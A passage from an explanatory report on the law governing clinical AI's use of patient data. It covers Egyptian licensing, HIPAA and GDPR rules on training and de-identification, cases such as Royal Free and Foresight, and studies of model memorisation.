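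Renewals could cause the same problem. A hospital must apply at least three months before its licence expires. If the Centre also has 90 working days (18 weeks) to decide renewals, a hospital that applied on the last permitted day could lose its licence before the Centre had to reply.

### The assistant in Cairo

Suppose that the Cairo hospital buys the assistant that summarises charts and watches for sepsis, and that the supplier's servers are in Germany. On the most cautious reading of the law, the hospital and supplier would need to take these steps:

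1. The hospital appoints and registers a data protection officer, because its licence application must identify one. The law describes the officer as an employee, but the regulations also refer to outside contractors.
2. It writes a consent form and gets the Centre's approval for the way it will collect consent. The form should cover the summaries, the alarm and the transfer to Germany. Whether one signature can cover all three is unsettled.
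3. It obtains a controller's licence that covers sensitive data. Because it may use data only for the purposes in the licence, it should list both of the assistant's jobs. It is unclear whether "treatment" alone would be broad enough.
4. The supplier signs a written contract with the hospital, obtains its own licence as a processor and appoints a representative in Egypt. It is doubtful how far Egypt could enforce this. Under the law's introductory articles, its criminal provisions reach a foreigner abroad only if the conduct is also a crime in that country, and working without an Egyptian licence is unlikely to be a crime in Germany.
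5. The hospital obtains a transfer licence that names Germany. Article 16 of the law sets separate conditions for sharing data with a foreign controller or processor, and it is unclear whether one licence satisfies both sets of rules.
6. Each patient, or a child's guardian, signs the form before the hospital sends any of that patient's data. The alarm has to skip everyone who has not signed, unless another law permits the hospital to include them.
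7. The hospital enters the consents, the supplier and the transfer in its registers, and switches the assistant on.

If the supplier later asked to train the next version of its AI on the hospital's records, these permissions would not be enough. The regulations generally limit a processor to the controller's purposes and its own licensed activity, with an exception for non-profit statistical or educational work if the person consents. For AI training, they require processors to cause no harm and to follow principles "recognized locally, regionally, and internationally", but do not name those principles. Egypt's clinical research law, Law 214 of 2020, may also apply, because it covers some retrospective studies of medical data as well as trials. In that case, the project would need ethical review and the participants' informed consent, whatever licence the supplier held.

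### What prior approval adds to consent

A licence can protect patients in ways that written consent cannot, because a patient cannot inspect a data centre in Germany or judge whether the supplier's security is adequate. The Centre can ask for technical certificates, limit the purposes for which the hospital uses data, and refuse a transfer that patients would have agreed to without reading the form. It can also send inspectors and suspend a licence. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the licensing and approval requirements give the Centre substantially more control than regulators have in many other countries.

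The effectiveness of licensing depends largely on whether the Centre can review applications properly. It handles applications from across the economy, and Kennedys expect a surge that could delay approvals and force some organisations to stop sending data. A hurried review would mostly check whether the hospital had filled in the forms. A licence lasts three years, during which the supplier may replace its model many times. The regulations require the hospital to amend its licence if it exceeds the permitted number of records, but they do not mention software changes.

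The Centre is also less independent than patients might want. The communications minister chairs its board, and four of its eleven seats belong to the defence ministry, the interior ministry, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority. No seat is reserved for doctors or patients. The board may well be competent to judge a hospital's security, but patients who worry about the state seeing their records have less reason to trust it.

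For a small clinic, the fee is rarely the main cost. A clinic organised as a company with 60,000 patient records would pay nothing for its licence, but it would still need a registered officer, electronic registers and a technical description of its systems. A doctor who practises alone with the same number of records would pay EGP 12,500 for a year's permit as a controller, because the exemption for permits stops at 25,000 records. The minimum fine for breaking the licensing rules is EGP 500,000, regardless of the provider's size. Shared officers and standard forms for ordinary practices would reduce the burden without weakening the protection much.

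The requirement of written consent is hardest to defend in an emergency, when a patient may arrive unconscious with no relative to call. Article 18 of Egypt's constitution makes it a crime to refuse treatment when life is in danger, and doctors cannot treat such a patient safely without recording and sharing health data. Doctors prosecuted for doing so without written consent could plead necessity under Article 61 of the Penal Code, which excuses an act needed to save someone from grave danger. A court would probably be sympathetic to that plea.

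The defence is weaker for the AI assistant. A doctor can read the chart without a summary, and nurses can watch for sepsis without an alarm, so a prosecutor could argue that sending the data to Germany was unnecessary. Yet a patient who is too ill to sign may be among those who need the alarm most. A cautious hospital would leave that patient out of the system, even though the law is meant to protect patients. Parliament could prevent this by adding an express exception for urgent care, with a duty to inform the patient afterwards and ask for consent to any further use.

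## Using patient records to train and test AI

Training an AI system on patient records mostly serves people other than those patients, some of whom are long discharged or dead. Health privacy law regulates the use of records largely by purpose, so a hospital that is allowed to give an AI system a chart can't assume it may also train the system on that chart. Testing raises the same problem, because running a new alarm on records from last year's patients cannot help those patients.

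Developers can train a single AI model on the records of millions of patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) lists several earlier examples. BEHRT used the records of 1.6 million patients, Med-BERT 28 million and MOTOR 55 million. Asking each patient for signed consent is unrealistic at that scale, so most of the legal argument is about which projects can go ahead without it.

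### Operations, research and products under HIPAA

HIPAA lets a hospital study its own records to improve its own care, because health care operations include quality improvement. Under 45 CFR 164.501, however, obtaining "generalizable knowledge" must not be the study's primary purpose. The same section defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to such knowledge. The same analysis of similar charts could therefore count as operations at one hospital and research at another because their staff had different aims.

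A project's aim can also change. A hospital might check its sepsis alarm for internal reasons, find something striking and decide that other hospitals should know about it. HHS has said that a hospital in this position should document the change of aim to show that it did not break the rule earlier.

Research requires each patient's authorization unless an exception applies. For AI the most important exception is the waiver in 45 CFR 164.512(i). An institutional review board, which is a committee that reviews the ethics of research, or a similar privacy board can grant one if it finds that:

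1. The project poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy. The researchers need adequate plans to protect identifiers and to destroy them as early as possible, and must promise in writing not to reuse or pass on the data, with narrow exceptions.
2. They could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
3. They could not practicably do it without PHI.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a model that forecasts how intensive-care patients will fare. The review board of the hospital group whose records they used approved the study and waived informed consent. (Informed consent comes from separate federal rules on research with human subjects. One board often decides on both waivers, but waiving consent does not by itself waive HIPAA authorization.)

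When a project uses the records of hundreds of thousands of past patients, researchers can easily show that asking each of them would be impracticable, so the patients are protected mainly by the board's judgement about privacy risk. That judgement doesn't cover everything a patient might object to, such as a company profiting from the results. If the board waives authorization, patients may never hear about the project.

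A supplier's work on its own product doesn't count as part of the hospital's treatment or operations. The supplier could use the research route if it meant to produce generalizable knowledge, but an improvement that it keeps as a trade secret hardly qualifies. Otherwise, it needs patients' authorization or de-identified data. Some suppliers look for permission in their contracts, which can't authorize most uses that the hospital couldn't make itself. Selling protected health information to the supplier also generally requires patients' authorization. For research, the hospital can accept only a fee that covers the cost of preparing and sending the data.

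### Purpose limitation and research under the GDPR

Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation must consider the factors in Article 6(4), which include how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards exist.

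The rules are looser for scientific research, which Article 5 of the GDPR presumes to be compatible with the original purpose if it meets the conditions in Article 89. But the hospital still needs a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception to the ban on using health data. Article 9(2)(j) provides an exception for research use that is necessary and based on EU or national law, which must be proportionate and protect people's rights. A developer must therefore also check the law of each country. In France, the data protection authority publishes standard methods for health research, and a hospital that cannot follow one of them has to apply for authorisation.

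The safeguards in Article 89 of the GDPR mainly limit how much personal data researchers use. Researchers must use data that no longer identify anyone if they can achieve their purpose that way. Otherwise, pseudonymisation is one of the measures they may need. The article also lets countries restrict some patients' rights, including the right to object, where those rights would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

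Since the research label brings these advantages, suppliers have a reason to claim it. Under the GDPR's preamble, "scientific research" includes technological development and privately funded work, but European data protection authorities have said that a research project must follow the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A supplier would have a reasonable case if it had a protocol, an ethics review and a plan to publish, but not if it only used its customers' records to develop its next release.

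### Three requests to the hospital

Suppose the supplier of the sepsis alarm makes three requests for the hospital's past records. The first is to adjust the alarm, which goes off too often on this hospital's wards. The second is to publish a study with the hospital on whether the alarm leads to earlier treatment. The third is to improve the version it sells to its other customers.

| Request | Ohio, under HIPAA | Lyon, under the GDPR |
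|---|---|---|
| Tune the alarm for this hospital | Health care operations, so no authorization | Article 9(2)(h), which covers care and the management of health services |
| Publish a study | Research, so authorization or a waiver under 164.512(i) | Article 9(2)(j), with the safeguards of Article 89 and French law |
| Improve the product for other customers | Authorization, unless the supplier uses de-identified data or the project qualifies as research | The supplier becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis and Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent |

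In Cairo, each request would also have to fit the patients' written consents and the hospital's licence.

The first and third requests can be hard to keep apart. If the supplier tunes the alarm on Ohio's patients and then copies the improved settings into its general product, it has used the records for both purposes, although the hospital agreed to only one. To prevent this, a hospital has to ask where both the records and the tuned model will go.

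### Royal Free and the lawsuits against Google

In 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London, began giving identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. The trust argued that patients had given implied consent because the app was for their direct care, but DeepMind was using the records to test whether the app was safe, and most of the patients had no kidney injury.

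In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *UK ICO investigation into the Royal Free’s use of patient data*. The ICO found that the trust had not told patients enough about this use of their records and that they would not have expected it. It was also not persuaded that a safety test needed so many records. The ICO did not fine the trust, which promised to establish a proper legal basis for future tests and commission an audit. Streams, the software being tested, used a fixed NHS formula and no machine learning, so the case is a precedent about testing any software on patients' records, including AI.

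*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested language models using pseudonymised records from a dataset of 2,125,549 people in north-west England. The models ran inside a secure research environment, and the researchers' access ended after five months. A local data access group approved the project after an assessment of the privacy risks, without requiring individual consent. The organisations that controlled the data could withdraw their whole patient populations, but this arrangement gave individual patients no such choice.

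Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients for misuse of private information. English law allows such a representative claim only if everyone in the group has the same interest, so Prismall's lawyers could rely only on facts that were true of every patient. Some patients might have records showing little more than a brief visit, and others had made their illness public themselves. The Court of Appeal held in December 2024 that the claim could not go ahead on that basis, so it did not have to decide whether the transfer was lawful.

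The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google several years of patient records to train models that predict what will happen to patients. The hospital had removed names but left in dates and doctors' free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify people by combining the records with other data it held, such as phone locations. The district court dismissed the case. In 2023 a US federal appeals court held that Dinerstein had no standing to sue, because the complaint did not allege that Google had identified anyone and the risk that it would was too speculative.

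Together these rulings leave patients in a weak position. The ICO could act against the Royal Free without proving harm to any particular person, but a patient in court usually has to show individual injury. If a company trains a model on records it had no right to, but nobody's private information leaks, a court may not recognise any injury.

### The Foresight model

Foresight was a much larger project, and the dispute over it was mainly about purpose. Researchers at University College London and King's College London designed the model to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a phone suggests the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, they trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. The companies that supplied the computing power had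 no access to the data or the model. The British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access, stressed that the data and the model stayed under NHS control.

Some of the data came from family doctors (GPs), who had shared it for research on Covid-19. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported that the doctors' representatives said nobody had told them about the training, and that NHS England paused the project in June 2025. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". The RCGP (2025) said a joint committee of doctors had also called on NHS England to refer itself to the ICO.

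NHS England describes Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes following the pandemic, which would arguably keep it within the original purpose. But its page also lists plans to expand beyond Covid research. A model trained on every kind of medical event learns about heart attacks and cancer as well as Covid. Researchers can promise to use it only for Covid questions, but that is a weaker safeguard than restricting what it learns.

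In July 2025 medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, complained to the ICO that NHS England could not show it had followed its own approval process. The group had found one line in a public register of data uses from 2020, three years before the project began. The ICO does not seem to have published its findings. When someone requested its correspondence with NHS England, the ICO withheld part of it (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

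The only detailed account of the outcome therefore comes from a critic of the project. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO treated NHS England as the controller and accepted its view that Foresight was a Covid project. It says the ICO also found that Health Data Research UK, the institute that houses the data science centre, was not a controller. medConfidential disputes the finding about the institute, citing a paper on Foresight that the researchers posted in August 2026. According to that paper, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, before they lost access. They had not yet asked to export any results. Foresight was still on hold in November 2026, and nobody had submitted it for fresh approval, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

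The government has since issued directions, in February 2026, that let NHS England share the same GP data with approved studies on other subjects, but only for patients who have given explicit consent or had someone give it on their behalf (NHS England, 2026). Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) reported that doctors' representatives had objected that repurposing the data without asking patients could damage trust. The new rule would not allow Foresight in its original form, because most of the 57 million patients have never joined such a study.

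### Secondary use under the European Health Data Space

If the supplier of the sepsis alarm applies for an EHDS permit instead of asking each hospital, its purpose must be on the list in Article 53 of the regulation. The list includes research, public health, official statistics, teaching and improving care. Research can include developing products, but it must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A better sepsis alarm would probably qualify even if the supplier sold it at a profit. Article 54 forbids some uses whatever their scientific merit. For example, an employer could not use the data to decide whom to hire, and a tobacco company could not use them to design a new cigarette.

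The health data access body then decides whether the supplier needs the data it asks for. The supplier gets anonymised data by default, and must explain why anonymised data would not be enough before it can get pseudonymised data. A data permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. The permit holder may not try to identify patients and must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

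The supplier never receives a copy of the records. It works in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs what each user does, and can download only non-personal data. The download limit could be a serious obstacle for AI developers, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. If the access body decided that the trained model contained personal data, the supplier could not take the model out of the environment and sell it.

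Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. The opt-out applies to permits granted afterwards, so projects that already have a permit may keep using the data. Countries can pass laws that let certain public bodies use the data despite an opt-out when the work serves an important public interest and those bodies cannot get the data another way in time.

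A separate opt-out covers the use of records in care. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2025) says that countries may choose to let patients block everyone except the provider that treated them from seeing their records. All countries must, however, offer the opt-out from secondary use. A patient who wants a hospital abroad to see their allergies, but does not want to help train a commercial model, could opt out of secondary use alone.

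### Opt-in and opt-out

Opt-in protects people who would refuse if asked, because a project can't treat their silence as agreement. The American research programme All of Us is opt-in, and volunteers consent to broad research use of their data when they enrol. Data shared with consent still need to be kept secure. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) used a language model that could run inside the programme's secure environment, partly because the programme's rules restrict the export of participants' data.

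An opt-out helps keep the data complete, which matters because people who consent differ from those who don't. Tu and colleagues documented this in 2004 in a Canadian stroke registry that had to ask for consent. Even in the better of its two phases, only about half of the eligible patients joined. Of those who joined, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not. Many of the sickest patients were presumably too ill to sign, or died before anyone could ask them. A sepsis alarm trained only on consenting patients could likewise have the least data on the patients who most need it.

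Asking patients for consent can bias the data, and the bias isn't always easy to predict. In 2009 Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that had asked patients for permission to use their records. Patients who agreed often differed from those who didn't in age, sex, income or health, but the direction of the difference varied between studies, so a developer cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment.

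In evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), Andrew Morris, the director of Health Data Research UK, argued for wide access to patient records. Morris said that large-scale data had shown within eight weeks that one dose of a Covid vaccine cut hospital admissions by 85%, which changed national policy. Morris also argued that polls may overestimate opposition to such research, because people are more supportive when they spend a weekend discussing the safeguards and benefits.

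These events are good evidence that people might agree once they understand a project, but poor evidence that people who have never heard of it have agreed, and an opt-out depends on those people. If patients don't know they can refuse, we can't infer what they want from the fact that they haven't. In England, more than a million people opted out of data sharing in a single month in 2021, after news spread of a plan to collect GP records nationally. Most of them could have opted out earlier, so the low numbers before then probably reflected ignorance at least as much as consent. The government paused the plan, and a minister promised two months of communication about its benefits in an answer published on Parallel Parliament (*Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*).

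An opt-out may also cover less than patients expect. According to ZME Science, Foresight's researchers left out people who had refused to share their GP records, but that refusal did not extend to hospital visits or vaccination records. A patient who had opted out could therefore still have been in the training data.

For training on whole populations, an opt-out is easier to defend than opt-in if people have a real chance to refuse. That would mean writing to patients directly, letting one refusal cover all their records, and publishing a list of projects they can check. Patients also have to be notified before training, because a developer generally can't remove one person's data from a finished model without retraining it. Under the EHDS, a patient who first heard of the opt-out in 2031 couldn't use it to withdraw their records from a project granted a permit in 2029, and the project could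 go on using them until 2039 or later.

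## When a record stops being personal data

The rules on training apply only to data about identifiable people. If a hospital alters its records enough, they no longer count as such data, and a supplier can train on them without authorization, a waiver or a legal basis. Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining de-identification* that the purpose of altering records this way is legal rather than technical. American and European law differ on when altered records stop being personal data.

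HIPAA calls health information "de-identified" if it does not identify a person and there is no reasonable basis to believe that anyone could use it to identify one. A hospital may reach that conclusion only by one of two methods. The GDPR uses the terms "pseudonymised" and "anonymous". Linking pseudonymised data to a particular person requires additional information, such as a table that matches codes to names, which the organisation keeps separately and protects. Anonymous data do not relate to any identified or identifiable person.

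Suppose a hospital removes everything on HIPAA's list of identifiers, gives each patient a random code and keeps the key that links codes to names. The file is de-identified under HIPAA as long as the hospital does not disclose the key or use the codes for anything except re-identifying patients. But under the GDPR it is still personal data for the hospital, because the hospital has the key.

A file can also fail in Ohio and pass in Lyon. Take a list that contains only the sex and admission date of each patient at a hospital that admits a hundred people a day. The dates are on HIPAA's list, so removing names is not enough. Yet about fifty patients share each combination, so the list could well be anonymous under the GDPR. (Egypt's Law 151 covers people whom someone could identify indirectly by linking data, so a coded file probably remains personal data for the Cairo hospital.)

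### HIPAA's two methods

Both methods are in 45 CFR 164.514, which appears in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. Under the method known as safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including those of the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints
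- places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, insurance, account and licence numbers
- identifiers and serial numbers of vehicles and of devices
- any other unique number, characteristic or code, apart from a random code of the kind described above

The file may keep the first three digits of a postal code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. It may also keep ages, but has to put everyone aged 90 or over in one group. Finally, the hospital must not actually know that someone could identify a patient from what is left. In its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Knowing that researchers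 have re-identified people in other files does not count as actual knowledge.

The other method is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient, alone or with other reasonably available information, is "very small", and must document the analysis. HHS has set no number for "very small" and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree. This method suits the sepsis alarm better because an expert can approve a file that keeps exact dates and times. Its weakness is that the hospital or supplier chooses the expert, and HHS does not have to check the analysis before the data are released.

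HIPAA also allows an intermediate form called a limited data set. The hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers and most other direct identifiers, but may keep full dates, towns and postal codes. The result is still PHI. The hospital can share it only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. De-identified data require no such agreement, as an article on Mondaq points out. A supplier that wants to improve its product and keep the results secret would therefore much prefer de-identified data. A supplier that already holds the hospital's records as a business associate can de-identify them itself for use as training data, but only if its contract allows this.

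### How many people match a record

Safe harbor removes obvious identifiers, but combinations of ordinary facts can still point to one person. Consider the smallest area the postal-code rule allows, with about 20,000 people, and assume for simplicity that both sexes and all 90 ages from 0 to 89 are equally common. Sex and year of birth then divide the population into 180 groups:

20,000 ÷ (2 × 90) ≈ 111 people per group

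Now add a diagnosis that affects 1 person in 10,000:

111 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.01 expected matches per group

Suppose someone knows that a neighbour, a woman born in 1961, has this disease. The chance that another woman of the same age in the area also has it is about 1%. If the file contains a matching record, it is almost certainly the neighbour's, and the rest of the record might reveal a psychiatric admission. Safe harbor lets the hospital keep every fact used to find her.

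The calculation is rough because ages are not evenly distributed and many diseases are more common in old age. Most three-digit postal areas are also much larger. In an area with 500,000 people, each group would contain about 2,800 people, and an average of about 0.28 other people would match. The neighbour would still be the only match about three times in four.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in 1997 that this was a practical problem. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, and used postal code, date of birth and sex to find the state governor's records in hospital data that supposedly identified nobody. (Safe harbor, which came later, would have cut the date of birth to a year and the postal code to its first three digits.)

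Sweeney's proposed remedy, k-anonymity, is based on "quasi-identifiers", the facts an outsider might already know about someone. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* records. In a file that covered all 20,000 people in the example, *k* would be about 111 if outsiders knew only sex and year of birth. If they also knew the rare diagnosis, *k* would fall to 1. The hospital could raise *k* by making the data coarser. With ten-year age bands, about 1,111 people would share each combination of sex and age band. If the hospital also replaced the diagnosis with a broad category that covers 1 person in 100, about 11 of them would match.

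Even then, an outsider can learn something without finding the right record. If all 11 people have HIV, the outsider learns that the neighbour has it. The hospital also has to guess what outsiders already know. An intensive-care record may hold hundreds of timed laboratory results, and probably no two patients have the same series. If the hospital treated all those results as quasi-identifiers, it would have to blur them until a sepsis model could learn little from them.

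Free-text notes are harder still to de-identify because they have no columns to make coarser. HHS requires hospitals to remove listed identifiers wherever they appear, including in notes. If a note contains ten identifiers on average and software finds 99% of them, about one note in ten would still contain at least one. Better software would reduce that share, but a note can also identify someone without a name or date. "Collapsed while keeping goal in the cup final" would identify the patient to anyone who was at the match. The notes that the University of Chicago's hospital gave Google raised this concern.

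### The GDPR's test

Under the GDPR, a record is personal data if anyone could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", considering cost, time, available technology and other objective factors. The regulation has no list of identifiers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, explains the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

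Under the EDPB's definition, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. For a file not to count as personal data, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice for everyone in it, though it need not be zero. If the likelihood is significant for even a few patients, the hospital has to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles those patients' records separately.

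The EDPB generally assumes that people obey laws against re-identification, unless there is evidence that they don't. It gives less weight to a promise in a contract, which the parties can change or ignore. It also warns against arguing that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident.

The draft's technical assessment covers whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or infer something about them. If none of these is possible, the hospital can safely treat the data as anonymous. If any is possible, the hospital must look further before it decides. The record of the neighbour with the rare disease would need this further review, because someone could isolate it by the diagnosis.

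### Coded data in a recipient's hands

If a hospital sends a company coded records and keeps the key, are the records personal data for the company? The EU's Court of Justice answered a similar question on 4 September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. Some respondents complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

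The court rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are always personal data as long as someone has the key. Coded data can be non-personal for a recipient only if the recipient cannot undo the coding or identify people by other means, such as checking the data against other information. If the recipient passes the data to someone who can identify the people in them, the data are personal for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient does with them.

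The SRB still lost on the duty to inform people. The court held that this duty depends on whether the data are personal for the organisation collecting them, at the time of collection. Since the SRB knew who had written each comment, it had to tell those people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court's press release, reports that the court set aside the lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets that regulation and the GDPR in the same way.

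For the hospital in Lyon, the ruling helps independent researchers more than it helps the assistant's supplier. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends coded excerpts to a research institute, which decides for itself how to use them. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on whether it can identify the patients. But a processor works on the hospital's behalf, so the data are personal for the processor if they are personal for the hospital. A supplier that writes chart summaries for the hospital therefore can't avoid the GDPR by asking for codes instead of names.

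The coded records on which the supplier trains its own product would probably be personal data in its hands, because it already handles the same patients' named charts and could match the two sets by laboratory results alone. The supplier might argue that it acts independently when it trains the product, which could work for a company with no other link to the hospital. Contract terms that forbid matching would help, but the supplier would also need to separate the two systems so that its training staff could not match the records.

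### Whether the definition has changed

The EU has not changed the GDPR's definition of personal data. Business groups wanted the Commission's narrower definition. Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), an alliance from eleven member states, told EU lawmakers that dropping it would undermine the simplification they had promised. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the narrower definition and, according to the privacy association IAPP, recommended that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

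The member states kept the old definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that their position adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. A working paper from the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, describes a possible Article 29a. The article would move parts of the GDPR's preamble on identifiability into the binding text and ask the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents recipients from identifying people. These changes would largely confirm the court's approach.

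### Whether a trained model is personal data

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. It contains no table of patients. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued on similar grounds that a large language model does not store personal data. However, a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

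In December 2024, at the request of the Irish authority, the EDPB addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to show that two things are very unlikely, given the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

1. Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set from the model itself.
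2. Someone obtains such data, deliberately or not, by asking the model questions.

Under the opinion, authorities should examine how the developer selected and cleaned the data and trained the model, and how well the model withstood attacks. They should also ask for documentation. A developer that has never tested its model would therefore struggle to show that the model is anonymous.

Whether a model still contains personal data affects everyone who later uses it. If a supplier trained the sepsis alarm unlawfully and personal data remain in it, the Lyon hospital should check how the supplier developed the alarm before using it. Authorities can order the supplier to delete the data or, if necessary, the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model itself, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful, though the hospital still needs a legal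 basis for the patient data it enters. This gives suppliers a reason to prevent memorisation, but it also means that a supplier could break the law during training and keep the model.

There is no equivalent opinion under HIPAA, and HHS does not seem to have published a test for whether a model's weights contain PHI. If someone could extract an identifiable patient's diagnosis from a model, it would be hard to argue that the weights contained no PHI.

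### How much models memorise

Dar and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, measured how much models that generate artificial medical images memorise their training data. Hospitals could share such images in place of real scans if they are not copies. The researchers trained models on several sets of CT, MRI and X-ray images, then used a separate AI system to look for copies of those images among the generated ones. It classed 37.2% of the patient data as memorised and 68.7% of the generated images as copies. Larger training sets and smaller models reduced copying, while training for too long increased it.

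These figures show that synthetic data is not necessarily anonymous, but they do not apply directly to a chart summariser or a sepsis alarm. An alarm that returns only a risk score has far fewer ways to reveal a scan or a sentence than a model designed to generate them. A copied scan also comes without a name, so an outsider would still have to work out whose it was.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li et al., 2025) tested language models adapted to medicine, including ones trained on more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. It found memorisation in every setting examined, at higher rates than earlier studies had reported for general text. Some of it was useful, such as recalling a clinical guideline, and some was harmless, such as repeating a standard disclaimer, but models also reproduced sensitive clinical content. A memorisation rate alone can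 therefore mislead a hospital, which also needs to know what the model repeats.

Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, which tested a model trained on coded hospital records. The model revealed more about a patient when the attacker already knew more about them. The practical danger is small if an attacker must first know a dozen of a patient's laboratory results to get the model to reveal another, but much larger if the patient's age and one rare diagnosis are enough. Developers should test whether the model reveals information to an attacker who knows that little, particularly about patients with unusual conditions.

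### Whether to rely on de-identification

The best argument for relying on de-identification is that it allows research on whole populations, including patients too ill to consent, at low risk to each person. In a 2011 test for HHS, Kwok and Lafky tried to match 15,000 records that met the HIPAA standard to a commercial database of named people. They correctly identified two patients, or 0.013%. Most people in a de-identified file therefore face little risk of being identified by a stranger using commercial data.

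Someone who knows more about a patient has a better chance of identifying their record. Yoo and colleagues (2018) matched newspaper stories about people in hospital to state hospital data from Maine and Vermont. Even after they reduced the data to the safe harbor standard, about 3% of the people named in the Maine stories and 11% of those in the Vermont stories matched a single record. The samples were small, and people whose accidents make the news are easier to find than most. But an average understates the risk to patients with rare diseases, unusual injuries or public lives, who bear most of it.

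The older tests also predate language models, which can read notes, search the web and compare the results cheaply. Lermen and colleagues showed in 2026 that such models could link pseudonymous online accounts to real people on a large scale. Hospital notes differ from forum posts, but they also contain the scattered personal details that made this possible. A hospital can't recall a file after releasing it, so it should consider beforehand what future tools could do with it.

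Stolen or misused records do more harm when they carry names, so it is worth de-identifying data wherever possible, even if this sometimes fails. That is a weaker reason to end all other protection once a file passes the de-identification test, as HIPAA does. Legislators could keep some duties in place without requiring consent. California, for example, generally prohibits re-identifying de-identified patient data and requires contracts for its sale to state that prohibition. Hospitals can go further by keeping de-identified records inside a secure environment like the one the EHDS requires.

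None of this helps a patient who objects to the use itself. Someone may not want to help a company build a commercial product, even if nobody could find their record in the training data. De-identification protects that patient's privacy but gives them no say in the project. A hospital that licenses de-identified records should at least publish who receives them, for what purpose, and what the hospital gets in return.

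## How much of a record an AI system may see and who answers for its supplier

De-identified data are of little use at the bedside, because an assistant that summarises a patient's chart must be able to identify the patient. The hospital can still limit how much of the chart the assistant can read. Suppose a surgeon asks for a patient's latest potassium result before a wrist operation. The surgeon needs one number, but an assistant with access to the whole chart can also read notes from a psychiatric admission ten years ago.

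### What the law requires when the question needs one result

Under HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, 45 CFR 164.502(b), covered entities and business associates must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose requires when they use it, disclose it or request it from another organisation. Under section 164.514(d), they may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless they can specifically justify needing all of it.

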